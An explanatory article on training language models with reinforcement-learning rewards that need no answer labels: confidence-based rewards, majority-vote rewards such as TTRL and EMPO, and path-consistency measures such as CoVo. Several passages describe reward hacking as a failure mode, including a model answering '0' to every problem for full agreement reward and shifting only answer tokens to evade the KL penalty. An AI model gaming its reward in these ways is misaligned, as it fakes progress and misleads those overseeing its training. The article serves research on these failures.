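# Consistency and volatility of sampled reasoning as rewards for training language models without answer labels

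## Training a language model to reason without answer labels

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. The same model can therefore attempt the same mathematics problem many times with different reasoning and often different answers. In reinforcement learning, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring attempts more probable. In the standard version, the reward depends on a known answer. Newer methods compute the reward from the attempts themselves, based on how much they agree on an answer or how steadily the reasoning in each one points to its final answer.

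Researchers call the model the *policy* when they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. A *path*, also called a "trajectory" or "rollout", is one sampled solution, including the reasoning steps and the final answer.

### From scores to updates

Much of this work uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on an openly available mathematical model. For each prompt, GRPO draws a group of G paths, gives path i a reward r_i, and converts the rewards into *advantages*:

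$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the correct answer to a prompt is 12 and four sampled paths end in 12, 15, 15 and 9. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation 0.433. The first path gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The update then moves the parameters in the direction

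$$\hat{A}_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{path}_i \mid \text{prompt}),$$

averaged over the paths. Here π_θ is the policy with parameters θ, and the gradient is the change in parameters that would raise the path's probability fastest. A positive advantage raises the probability of a path and a negative one lowers it. Every token in a path carries the same advantage, so a sound step inside a path that ends wrongly loses probability along with the mistake. GRPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to move very far in a single update.

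The older algorithm PPO gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation. But if all four paths are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation, however, gives extra weight to questions where almost all answers are right or almost all are wrong. With 64 paths per question, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, the only correct path in a group would get an advantage of about 7.9.

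### The KL penalty

Training usually includes a second term, which keeps the policy near its starting point:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r\,\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two agree. The reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the weight of the KL term. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the term for rewards that come from a learned model by explaining that a policy trained on the reward alone may exploit the reward's errors. Rewards computed without labels also have errors, so the same reasoning applies.

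GRPO estimates the divergence token by token as ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the policy has raised a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.8, then ρ is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.19 before multiplying by the weight β. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, and label-free methods have often used much smaller values.

Evidence on whether the penalty helps is mixed. *AGPO* (2026), which tests a GRPO variant with correctness rewards, reports 77.2% on the MATH problem set with β at zero and 76.3% with β at 0.001, although performance without the penalty dropped noticeably after hundreds of updates. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made GRPO collapse when models were trained from scratch with a sparse reward at the end. The two set-ups are quite different, and the second penalised distance from the policy that had generated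 the samples because no earlier model existed.

The penalty may also be weak where it is most needed with a label-free reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) observes that the penalty adds up over tokens, so shifting five answer tokens incurs a hundredth of the penalty for shifting 500 reasoning tokens by the same amount each. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model can collect it with the smallest penalty by leaving the reasoning roughly as it was and changing the answer.

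### Gold rewards and why people want to do without them

The known correct answer is the *gold label*, and the reward of 1 or 0 for matching it is the *gold reward*. Training on the gold reward works very well. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for correct final answers and for a prescribed output format, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They think the key was hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power.

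Verifiers are expensive because someone must work out an answer to each new mathematics problem and write tests for each new programming task. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that automatic scoring does not remove this cost, because every extension to new tasks needs new targets. Many fields also have no reference answers. A short-story prompt or an open-ended question may have several good answers whose merits depend on context, and a learned reward model, the usual substitute for a verifier, has its own biases. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that as models reach the limit of human expertise, reliable labels become increasingly infeasible to obtain.

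Training without labels removes the answer key, but people still choose or write the questions in most of these experiments.

### Rewards from the token probabilities of one path

An *intrinsic reward* is one computed only from the model's own outputs or probabilities, without labels, tools or another model. The simplest intrinsic rewards, called *certainty-based rewards*, measure how confident the model was in the tokens of a single path. They are based on the observation that models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar or difficult problems, and more often right when they are confident.

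Write p_t for the policy's distribution over the vocabulary V at token t of a path with T tokens. The entropy

$$H(p_t) = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

is low when the probability sits on a few tokens and high when it is spread out. RENT, the method that Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewards a path with the negative of its average entropy:

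$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, use the sum of the entropies where RENT uses the average, so that under their reward each additional uncertain token lowers the score. They also test a second reward that ignores the tokens the model might have written and looks only at those it did write:

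$$r = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t(y_t) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is the log-probability of the complete path y given the prompt x. Its average over sampled paths is the negative entropy of the policy's distribution over complete paths.

Intuitor, from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses a measure called self-certainty, the average divergence of the policy's distribution from the uniform distribution U:

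$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V}\log\left(|V|\,p_t(v)\right)$$

This score replaces the gold reward in the advantage formula, and the rest of GRPO is unchanged. The score comes from the current policy, so it changes during training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes scoring with the current policy rather than a frozen copy as a guard against reward hacking, in which the policy collects reward without doing the task better.

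Entropy and self-certainty both measure a model's confidence, but neither is a probability of being right, and they can rank the same distributions differently. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the distribution (0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03) has entropy 0.40 and self-certainty 1.27, while (0.6, 0.398, 0.001, 0.001) has entropy 0.69 and self-certainty 2.43. The first is more confident by entropy because its entropy is lower, but the second is more confident by self-certainty because its self-certainty is higher. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it rises sharply as the probabilities of unlikely tokens approach zero.

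Suppose the four paths from the earlier example, ending in 12, 15, 15 and 9, have average entropies of 0.60, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. Their RENT advantages are then −1.34, +1.34, +0.45 and −0.45, so training makes the only correct path less likely and the most confident wrong path more likely. The effect on a real model depends on how often it produces groups like this one.

Early results suggest that, for some models, training without answer labels can come close to training with gold rewards. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 problems from the MATH set, with seven paths per problem and β at 0.005. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 held-out problems, rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for gold rewards. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark far from the training material, accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the gold-reward model fell slightly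 to 8.5%. Agarwal and colleagues used the token-level entropy reward to train a Qwen model of seven billion parameters, with β at 0.001. Its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 42.9%, compared with 42.1% for GRPO with gold rewards. They chose when to stop each run using a validation set, and if that choice relied on accuracy, the training still depended on labels.

The same paper also reports weaker results. On Llama-3.1-8B, which is from a different model family, the token-level reward raised accuracy on MATH from 40.6% to 41.0%, while gold rewards with a similar algorithm reached 52.0%. On a task of predicting an individual's values from earlier statements, a Qwen model went from 65.9% to 66.0%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model that is already capable at the task and whose confidence correlates with correctness.

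Part of the gain may have little to do with confidence. Prabhudesai and colleagues ran two controls on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one that rewarded only the correct output format and one that assigned rewards of 0 or 1 at random. RENT raised AIME accuracy from 11.0% to 27.0%, while both controls raised it to 15.6%. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy was 50.2% before training, 52.8% with random rewards and 57.7% with RENT, so random rewards produced about a third of RENT's improvement. For most of these benchmarks, the model was trained on the test questions without their answers.

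### Rewards from comparing paths

A single reasoning path can be rewarded only for the model's confidence in what it wrote. Sampling several paths for the same prompt also makes it possible to measure how much they disagree. The most common way to use this disagreement is a *majority vote*, which treats the most frequent final answer as the gold label and gives a reward of 1 to each path that ends in it. This requires answers that a program can extract and compare, so it works for a number at the end of a mathematics problem but generally not for a piece of code.

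The vote uses only each path's final answer. CoVo, introduced by Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, also uses the path's *intermediate states*. An intermediate state is the prompt plus the first few reasoning steps of a path, before the final answer. At each state, CoVo measures the probability the model assigns to the path's own answer and to the answers that other paths reached. The reward is higher for paths where the model starts to favour the path's own answer early and continues to favour it.

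He and colleagues group CoVo with majority voting because both need multiple reasoning paths. Yang and colleagues distinguish agreement on answers from agreement along the path. This distinction is more useful for judging evidence because a model can change its final answers without changing its reasoning, and only a signal based on the steps within the path could detect the difference.

### External checks

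All of these rewards come from the policy's own distribution. An *external reward* uses evidence from outside the policy, and it does not have to involve a gold label. A computer can run a program against tests, check a proof in a formal language such as Lean, or evaluate a proposed integral numerically at sampled points. This is practical because checking a solution is often far easier than finding one. He and colleagues consider external rewards more promising in the long run because their quality does not depend on the model's own output distribution. For example, a compiler applies the same rules to programs from strong and weak models.

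External checks are also imperfect. Yang and colleagues point out that people write the tests, and that incomplete tests can reward unintended behaviour. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may be a poor translation of the original question. Using a tool doesn't make a reward external either, since a model may run Python while reasoning and still be rewarded for matching a stored answer.

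The larger difficulty is that intrinsic rewards have rarely been tested where they would be most valuable, on tasks such as writing essays and giving much everyday advice, which have no automatic check like a compiler. Most experiments use mathematics, partly because researchers need known answers to measure whether label-free training worked. The value-prediction task of Agarwal and colleagues is one of the few tests further from mathematics, and it showed almost no gain.

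The value of an intrinsic signal depends on whether it tracks correctness, so that the right paths among those a given model samples tend to score higher, and whether it still does so once the model is trained on it. A signal that tracks correctness at first may stop doing so during training, because each update changes the probabilities from which the next reward is computed. Zhang and colleagues give the extreme case for majority voting, in which a model answers "0" to every problem and receives the full reward because all its answers agree.

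## Agreement among final answers as a reward

Researchers used voting to choose answers before they used it to train models. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 paths per question and returned the most frequent final answer, a procedure they called self-consistency. If G paths end in the answers a_1 to a_G, the chosen answer is

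$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{G} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

where the indicator **1** is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, PaLM-540B (a Google model with 540 billion parameters) scored 56.5% with greedy decoding, which writes a single path by taking the most probable token each time. Voting raised this to 74.4% without changing any parameters. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, went only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

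Agreement among answers also provides information that a path's probability doesn't. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the path's length-adjusted probability and got 74.1% accuracy, about the same as with unweighted votes, because the model gave right and wrong paths similar probabilities. With a GPT-3 model, choosing the answer from the single most probable path helped much less than voting.

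Self-consistency requires sampling many reasoning paths for each question. Wang and colleagues suggested using it to produce training data instead, so that a single path from the trained model would be about as good as a majority vote over many.

### Learning from pairs of paths

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, did this with pairs. Their method, ScPO, samples k paths for a problem and picks one path y⁺ with the most common answer and one path y⁻ with the least common. If V(y) is the number of paths that share y's answer, the pair gets the weight

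$$w = \frac{V(y^+) - V(y^-)}{k}$$

and the training loss is

$$-w\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_t(y^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_t(y^-)}\right) - \frac{\alpha w}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+).$$

Here σ is the logistic function, π_t is the model at the start of the round, |y⁺| is the preferred path's length, and α and β are constants. The first term falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred path relative to the rejected one. The second falls when the model raises the preferred path's probability, regardless of the rejected path's.

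Suppose 16 paths for the problem in the previous section end in 15 six times, in 12 five times, in 9 three times, and in 10 and 20 once each. ScPO would pair a path ending in 15 with one ending in 10 or 20, at a weight of 5/16. It would not use the paths ending in 12, the correct answer. In their mathematics experiments, though, Prasad and colleagues dropped any problem whose top answer had less than half the votes, which would exclude this one.

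After two rounds, Llama-3 8B rose from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K and from 14.5% to 19.7% on MATH. The same kind of training with gold labels reached 64.3% and 20.3%. Fine-tuning on the majority answers alone, without rejected paths, reached 56.7% and 17.0%. Labels still had some influence, because the team used labelled development problems to choose the vote threshold and the stopping point.

A higher vote threshold gives more reliable preference pairs but fewer of them. On MATH, requiring 10% of the votes gave 6,700 pairs, in which the preferred path was correct 18 percentage points more often than the rejected one. Requiring 70% raised this margin to 68 points but left fewer than 700 pairs. After one round of training, accuracy was 15.4% with the 10% threshold, 17.4% with 50%, and 14.8% with 70%.

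### Two ways to score every path

ScPO uses two paths per problem and ignores the rest. Two methods from April 2025 score all of them and pass the scores to GRPO. The first, test-time reinforcement learning or TTRL, comes from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, and uses a hard vote:

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}].$$

The other is EMPO, from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*. It rewards a path with the share of paths in its *answer group*, meaning all the paths for the prompt that end in the same answer:

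$$r_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\mathbf{1}[a_j = a_i].$$

The 16 paths above get these scores:

| Final answer | Paths | Hard-vote reward | Advantage | Frequency reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 1 | +1.29 | 0.375 | +0.88 |
| 12 (correct) | 5 | 0 | −0.77 | 0.313 | +0.29 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | −0.77 | 0.188 | −0.88 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.77 | 0.063 | −2.06 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | −0.77 | 0.063 | −2.06 |

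The hard vote treats the correct answer, with five votes, the same as an answer that came up once. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises TTRL for this, because the vote discards everything about the distribution of answers except its peak. The frequency reward keeps more of the distribution and here makes the correct paths somewhat more likely, but it still favours the wrong answer over the right one. Its average over the group is the sum of the squared answer shares (0.28 here), which reaches its maximum of 1 when every path gives the same answer, so the frequency reward, like the hard vote, leads towards unanimity.

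### Training on the test questions

TTRL trains on the questions of the benchmark itself, with the answers withheld. For each question, the program samples 64 paths, takes the vote, and trains on 32 of them. Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark. AMC is another school mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Accuracy before and after training, as an average over sampled paths, was:

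| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

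With TTRL, a model learned to answer more accurately in a single path than it previously had by voting, although its earlier voting accuracy might seem to be the limit for a model trained on its own votes. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, report from the TTRL experiments that the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. A single path from the trained model was 83.4% accurate, much better than a vote of 64 paths from the original. Zuo and colleagues attribute this partly to TTRL taking a new vote at every step, so a better model produces better labels. They also trained the same model on the MATH500 questions with the gold answers, and the accuracy curve for TTRL came close to the curve for that training.

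The size of these gains depends partly on how badly the untrained model did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts at 46.7% in the TTRL experiments, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues measured 64.8% on MATH for the same model, using greedy decoding and a system prompt that they found helped. In another TTRL experiment, the untrained 1.5B model solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH500 problems, with responses averaging 2,339 tokens. After training on those problems, it solved 71.2% of them, and its responses averaged 624 tokens. Such a large gain on easy problems, with much shorter answers, probably came in part from learning to finish and present solutions properly. On the hardest problems the rise was smaller, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

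Zuo and colleagues also looked at why training worked on AIME, where the initial vote was right on only 37% of problems. *Reward accuracy*, the share of paths on which the intrinsic reward agrees with the gold reward, was still 92%. They attribute this to what they call a "lucky hit". When the vote picks a wrong answer as the label, a path with a different wrong answer still gets the correct reward of 0. If the winning wrong answer has share m of the paths and the right answer has share c, the reward is correct on 1 − m − c of them. This share is high when answers scatter, but it is only 5/16 in the example above.

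Reward accuracy makes the vote look better than it is on hard problems, though. Single paths were right 12.9% of the time on AIME, so giving every path a reward of 0 would match the gold reward on about 87% of paths but teach the model nothing. When the voted label is wrong, every path with a positive advantage is wrong. Wilson and colleagues offer a different explanation, that errors on different prompts largely cancel when GRPO adds up the updates for a batch.

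### Grouping answers by meaning

EMPO trains on questions that are not in the test set. It discards questions on which the answers are very scattered, because the largest group of answers is then unreliable. It also discards questions on which nearly all the answers agree, to limit overconfidence. Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems, sampling seven reasoning paths for each. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO with gold answers.

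They also tried questions from physics, economics and other subjects, where two answers can mean the same thing in different words. They used a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters to identify equivalent answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 32.1% to 50.1%, compared with 54.5% when trained with gold answers. But without this training, the model scored 46.8% when given five worked examples, so much of the improvement may come from learning how to answer this kind of question.

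### From agreement to correctness

All these methods rely on the same argument:

1. Paths that reason correctly end in the same answer, even if they take different routes.
2. Paths that go wrong do so in different ways, so their answers scatter.
3. The right answer is therefore more common than any single wrong answer.
4. With enough samples, the most common answer in the sample is the policy's most common answer, and so it is probably right.

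The first premise is fairly safe for a problem with one correct answer that a program can recognise in its various forms. The argument depends mostly on the second, which Wang and colleagues propose as a hypothesis. Prasad and colleagues assume that mistakes are often random. The conclusion has some support. Both groups found that answers with a larger share of the votes were more often right, and Prasad and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between vote share and accuracy.

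Suppose the policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Most paths are wrong, but in a sample of 64 the right answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong one about six, so the right answer wins the vote about 99.9% of the time. Voting can therefore find the right answer even when the model is usually wrong, as long as its mistakes are spread across different answers.

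A policy might still reach the right answer 40% of the time but reach one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, with the remaining 15% spread over rare ones. This could happen if a problem asks for a diameter and many paths stop at the radius. In a sample of 64, the wrong answer leads by about three votes on average, with a standard deviation of about seven. If ties are settled by a coin toss, the wrong answer wins about 67% of the time. It wins about 81% of the time with 256 samples and about 96% with 1,024. Voting therefore does worse here than a single path, which is right 40% of the time. Larger samples make the result worse because they identify the policy's most common answer more reliably, and that answer is wrong.

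The winning answer's vote share doesn't show whether it is correct either, because the wrong winner in the second case has more votes than the right winner in the first. The gap between the winner and the runner-up would distinguish these two cases, but it wouldn't identify a wrong answer that 70% of paths reach through a shared misconception.

The second case may be common on complex reasoning tasks, where Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions are often in the minority. It should also be more common when there are few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, all mistakes lead to the same answer, so the vote is right only if most paths are. With four options, mistakes can split among three wrong answers, but this helps only a little, which may be one reason TTRL gained so little on GPQA.

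Training can then reinforce the error, since a wrong answer that wins one vote becomes more likely to win the next. He and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training on votes converges towards the initial majority. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed individual MATH500 problems through TTRL. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 53.8% of problems ended up degraded and 0.2% newly learned, even though overall accuracy looked stable or slightly better. The damage seems to depend a lot on the model, since the figures for Qwen3-4B were 0.8% and 0.4%.

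### What the vote cannot see

EMPO uses a language model to group matching answers, which extends voting from numbers to short free-form answers. The quality of the grouping matters, because reward hacking was frequent when Zhang, Wu and colleagues used an older and smaller model for it.

The constant answer "0" from the end of the previous section earns full reward under both formulas. It is also hard to escape because when all 16 paths end in 0, every advantage is zero, and only a KL penalty would pull the policy back.

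The vote also does not check the reasoning. In an example from Wang and colleagues, PaLM correctly answers that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but cites population figures that are not quite right. A reward based on the final answer would reinforce those figures along with the conclusion, whether the answer was judged by vote or against a gold label.

### Repairs

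One response, *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), samples paths for a question and for a rephrased version, and uses the majority answer to each as the label for the other. If the 16 paths above favour 15 but the rephrased question yields 12, the five paths that correctly reached 12 get the reward. With this method, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 81.2% on MATH500, against 79.8% with plain voting, and 93.7% on GSM8K, against 89.8%. It did slightly worse on AIME 2024, with 15.1% against 15.8%. A second version takes its labels from a slowly updated copy of the model. Across the paper's experiments, the methods beat other label-free rewards by 3.31% on average.

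Rephrasing a question should help with errors caused by its wording. It will help less with a mathematical misconception, which is likely to produce the same error however the question is worded. A model that answers "0" to everything also still gets full reward on both versions.

*CoVerRL* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to verify solutions. Votes provide labels for training the verifier, which in turn helps to filter the votes. The method addresses what the paper calls a "consensus trap", in which answers become less diverse and reward accuracy falls as the model grows confident in systematic errors. The paper reports improvements of 4–6% over label-free baselines on mathematics, for both Qwen and Llama models. Because the solver and verifier share parameters, they may also make the same errors.

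*TRUER* (2026) uses a separate model to correct the rewards. For Qwen3-1.7B on AMC problems, this raised reward accuracy from 74.8% to 89.2% and closed 38.5% of the gap to training with gold labels. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500, it raised reward accuracy only from 95.5% to 96.4% but closed 67.6% of the gap. The gain in reward accuracy therefore seems to be a poor predictor of the gain from training.

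*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds evidence from outside the model. In plain TTRL, a popular wrong answer earns the reward, and its share of the vote grows from round to round. Checking the reasoning paths with a tool can stop such an answer from winning the vote. A program that repeats a calculation can catch an arithmetic error, but if a path has misread the question, the program may correctly compute the wrong quantity.

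## Measuring which answer a partial solution favours

A majority vote gives the same credit to two paths that end at 12, even if one pointed to 12 from its first step and the other pointed to 15 until its last line. To tell them apart, a program can stop each path at several points and measure which answer the model favours there. The most direct way is to append a candidate answer to the unfinished solution and read off the probability the model gives it.

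### The distance to an answer

CoVo, the method of Zhang and colleagues, first cuts a path into T steps, t_0 to t_{T−1}, by a fixed rule such as starting a new step at every line break. State s_i is the prompt followed by the first i steps, so the first state is the prompt alone and the last contains every step except the final one. The *distance* from a state to an answer y is the average negative log-probability per token:

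$$d(s_i, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta\left(y_j \mid s_i, y_{<j}\right)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, y_j is its j-th token and y_{<j} is the sequence of tokens before it. If the model gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.2, the distance is (0.69 + 1.61)/2 = 1.15. A distance of 0 means the model is certain of the answer. To compute the distance, the model only scores text that the program supplies.

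*Landscape of Thoughts* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure to draw maps of how language models reason. It uses the exponential of the formula above, called perplexity, and scales the distances at each state to add up to 1. Neither difference affects which answer is closest. Its candidate answers were the options of multiple-choice questions, while CoVo takes them from the sampled paths. If the paths for a prompt reach K different answers, each path gets a matrix **D** with T rows and K columns, where D[i, k] is the distance from state i to answer k. The path's own answer goes in the first column.

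The four paths in the first section ended in 12, 15, 15 and 9, so K is 3. Suppose the path that ended in 12 has four steps and this matrix:

| State | Distance to 12 (own answer) | Distance to 15 | Distance to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_0: prompt only | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| s_1: after one step | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| s_2: after two steps | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| s_3: after three steps | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

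Before any reasoning, the model favours 15. It favours 12 after the first step, 15 again after the second, and 12 strongly after the third. Zhang and colleagues summarise each row by dividing the distance to the path's own answer by the smallest distance to any other answer, which gives 1.33, 0.80, 1.29 and 0.14 here. A value below 1 means the state favours the path's own answer. Consistency and volatility, the two measures that CoVo computes from the matrix, depend only on which entry in each row is smallest.

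The closest answer isn't always the most probable one, because the formula averages over tokens. Suppose the model writes each digit as a separate token. At s_0, the full answer 15 then has probability e^(−2 × 0.9) = 0.17, while the one-token answer 9 has probability e^(−1.5) = 0.22. So 9 is more probable, but 15 has the smaller distance. Some correction for length is reasonable, since long answers would otherwise look distant just because they have more tokens. But averaging favours answers with predictable endings. Adding a unit that the model always writes after the number makes an answer look closer without making it more probable.

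The matrix also has columns only for answers that some path reached. If every sampled path is wrong, the matrix can show only which wrong answer the model favours. If every path agrees, there is a single column and every state trivially favours it, so Zhang and colleagues concentrate on prompts where the paths reach several answers.

### What the maps of reasoning showed

Zhou and colleagues sampled ten reasoning paths for each of 50 questions from four multiple-choice datasets, mostly with Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They placed the states along each path on a two-dimensional map, where states with similar distances to the answers lie close together. Intermediate states were closest to the same answer as the final state more often in correct paths than in incorrect ones, and CoVo turns this pattern into a reward.

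They also report that wrong paths settle on their answers sooner than right ones. On one of their maps, wrong paths gathered around wrong answers after only 20–40% of their steps, while right paths reached the right answer in the last 20%. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' curves for MATH and for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where right paths approached their answers in the early to middle states and wrong paths fluctuated and converged late.

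The results may conflict partly because the two groups measured convergence differently. Zhou and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithm of the distance along each path, and report the factor by which the fitted distance changes at each step. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the factor was 0.975 for wrong paths and 1.026 for right ones, so the fitted distance grew slightly on right paths. A straight-line fit might show this growth if a path wandered for a long time and then jumped to its answer. The paper also defines the distance inconsistently, as the distance to the path's own last state in one place and to the correct answer in another. The evidence on timing is therefore weak, but both groups found that the states of right paths agree more with where the path ends.

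This agreement does not reliably indicate how good a model is. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it averaged 0.51 for both the smallest and the largest Llama model. But on mathematics questions from the harder MMLU-Pro, it was 0.52 for the largest model and between 0.17 and 0.26 for the three smaller ones.

### Letting the model finish

The distance measures what the model would answer if it had to stop reasoning immediately, which can differ from the answer it would reach by continuing. For example, if a state ends just before a long multiplication, the model may give no number a high probability, even if almost every continuation would reach the same product. The alternative is to let the model continue from the state several times and compare the answers. This also works with closed models that return only text, whereas computing the distance requires the model's probability for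 an answer that the program chooses.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, use this approach to try to stop the gold reward from reinforcing lucky guesses in models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They checked 100 responses with correct answers on each of six benchmarks. An average of 25 per benchmark had faulty reasoning, and 64 did on the mathematics benchmark MathVision.

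Their method, Self-Consistency Sampling, works as follows:

1. The model writes a path, and the program keeps only the first part of it, 80% in most of their experiments.
2. The program adds a little random noise to the image.
3. The model writes a new ending from the truncated path. The program repeats this N times, usually four or eight, with different noise.
4. The program counts the distinct answers among the new endings, |A|, and adds a consistency reward to the gold reward and a small reward for correct formatting:

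$$r_{\mathrm{con}} = c\,\frac{N - |A|}{N}$$

The constant c sets the weight of the consistency reward. If all four endings answer B, the reward is 0.75c. If three answer B and one answers D, it is 0.5c. Two Bs and two Ds also earn 0.5c, because the formula does not depend on how often each answer occurs. It also does not depend on the original path's answer, so a path that answered A would get the full consistency reward if all four new endings answered B, although it would lose the gold reward if A was wrong.

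Wang, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks. Adding the consistency reward to GRPO raised accuracy from 63.6% to 64.5%. With RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each path's reward with the average of the others, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 65.5%. Much of that larger gain closed the gap with the other three algorithms they tested, which were all more accurate than RLOO without the consistency reward. Truncating and resampling without image noise accounted for 5.2 of the 7.7 points RLOO gained. The share of correct responses with faulty reasoning fell from 25% to about 21%.

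The method assumes that correct reasoning leads to one answer and faulty reasoning to several. To test the assumption about correct reasoning, Wang, Xu and colleagues took correctly reasoned responses, removed only the final answer and resampled it four times. They got between 1.0 and 1.1 distinct answers on average. This is a weak test, because the remaining reasoning had often nearly stated the answer. The assumption about faulty reasoning fails whenever the mistake comes early and the rest follows from it. If the reasoning starts from a misread diagram, all four endings may agree on the same wrong letter. The gold reward catches this error in their set-up, but a label-free version of the reward could not detect it.

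*Beyond the Last Answer* (Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem, 2025) resamples from many points in one path instead of a single cut. It splits a long solution into "subthoughts" at words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", which often introduce a change of direction. The model then completes the solution from the end of each subthought, and the most frequent answer replaces the original one. In one example, the original path ended in 50, but the most frequent answer was the correct one, 96.

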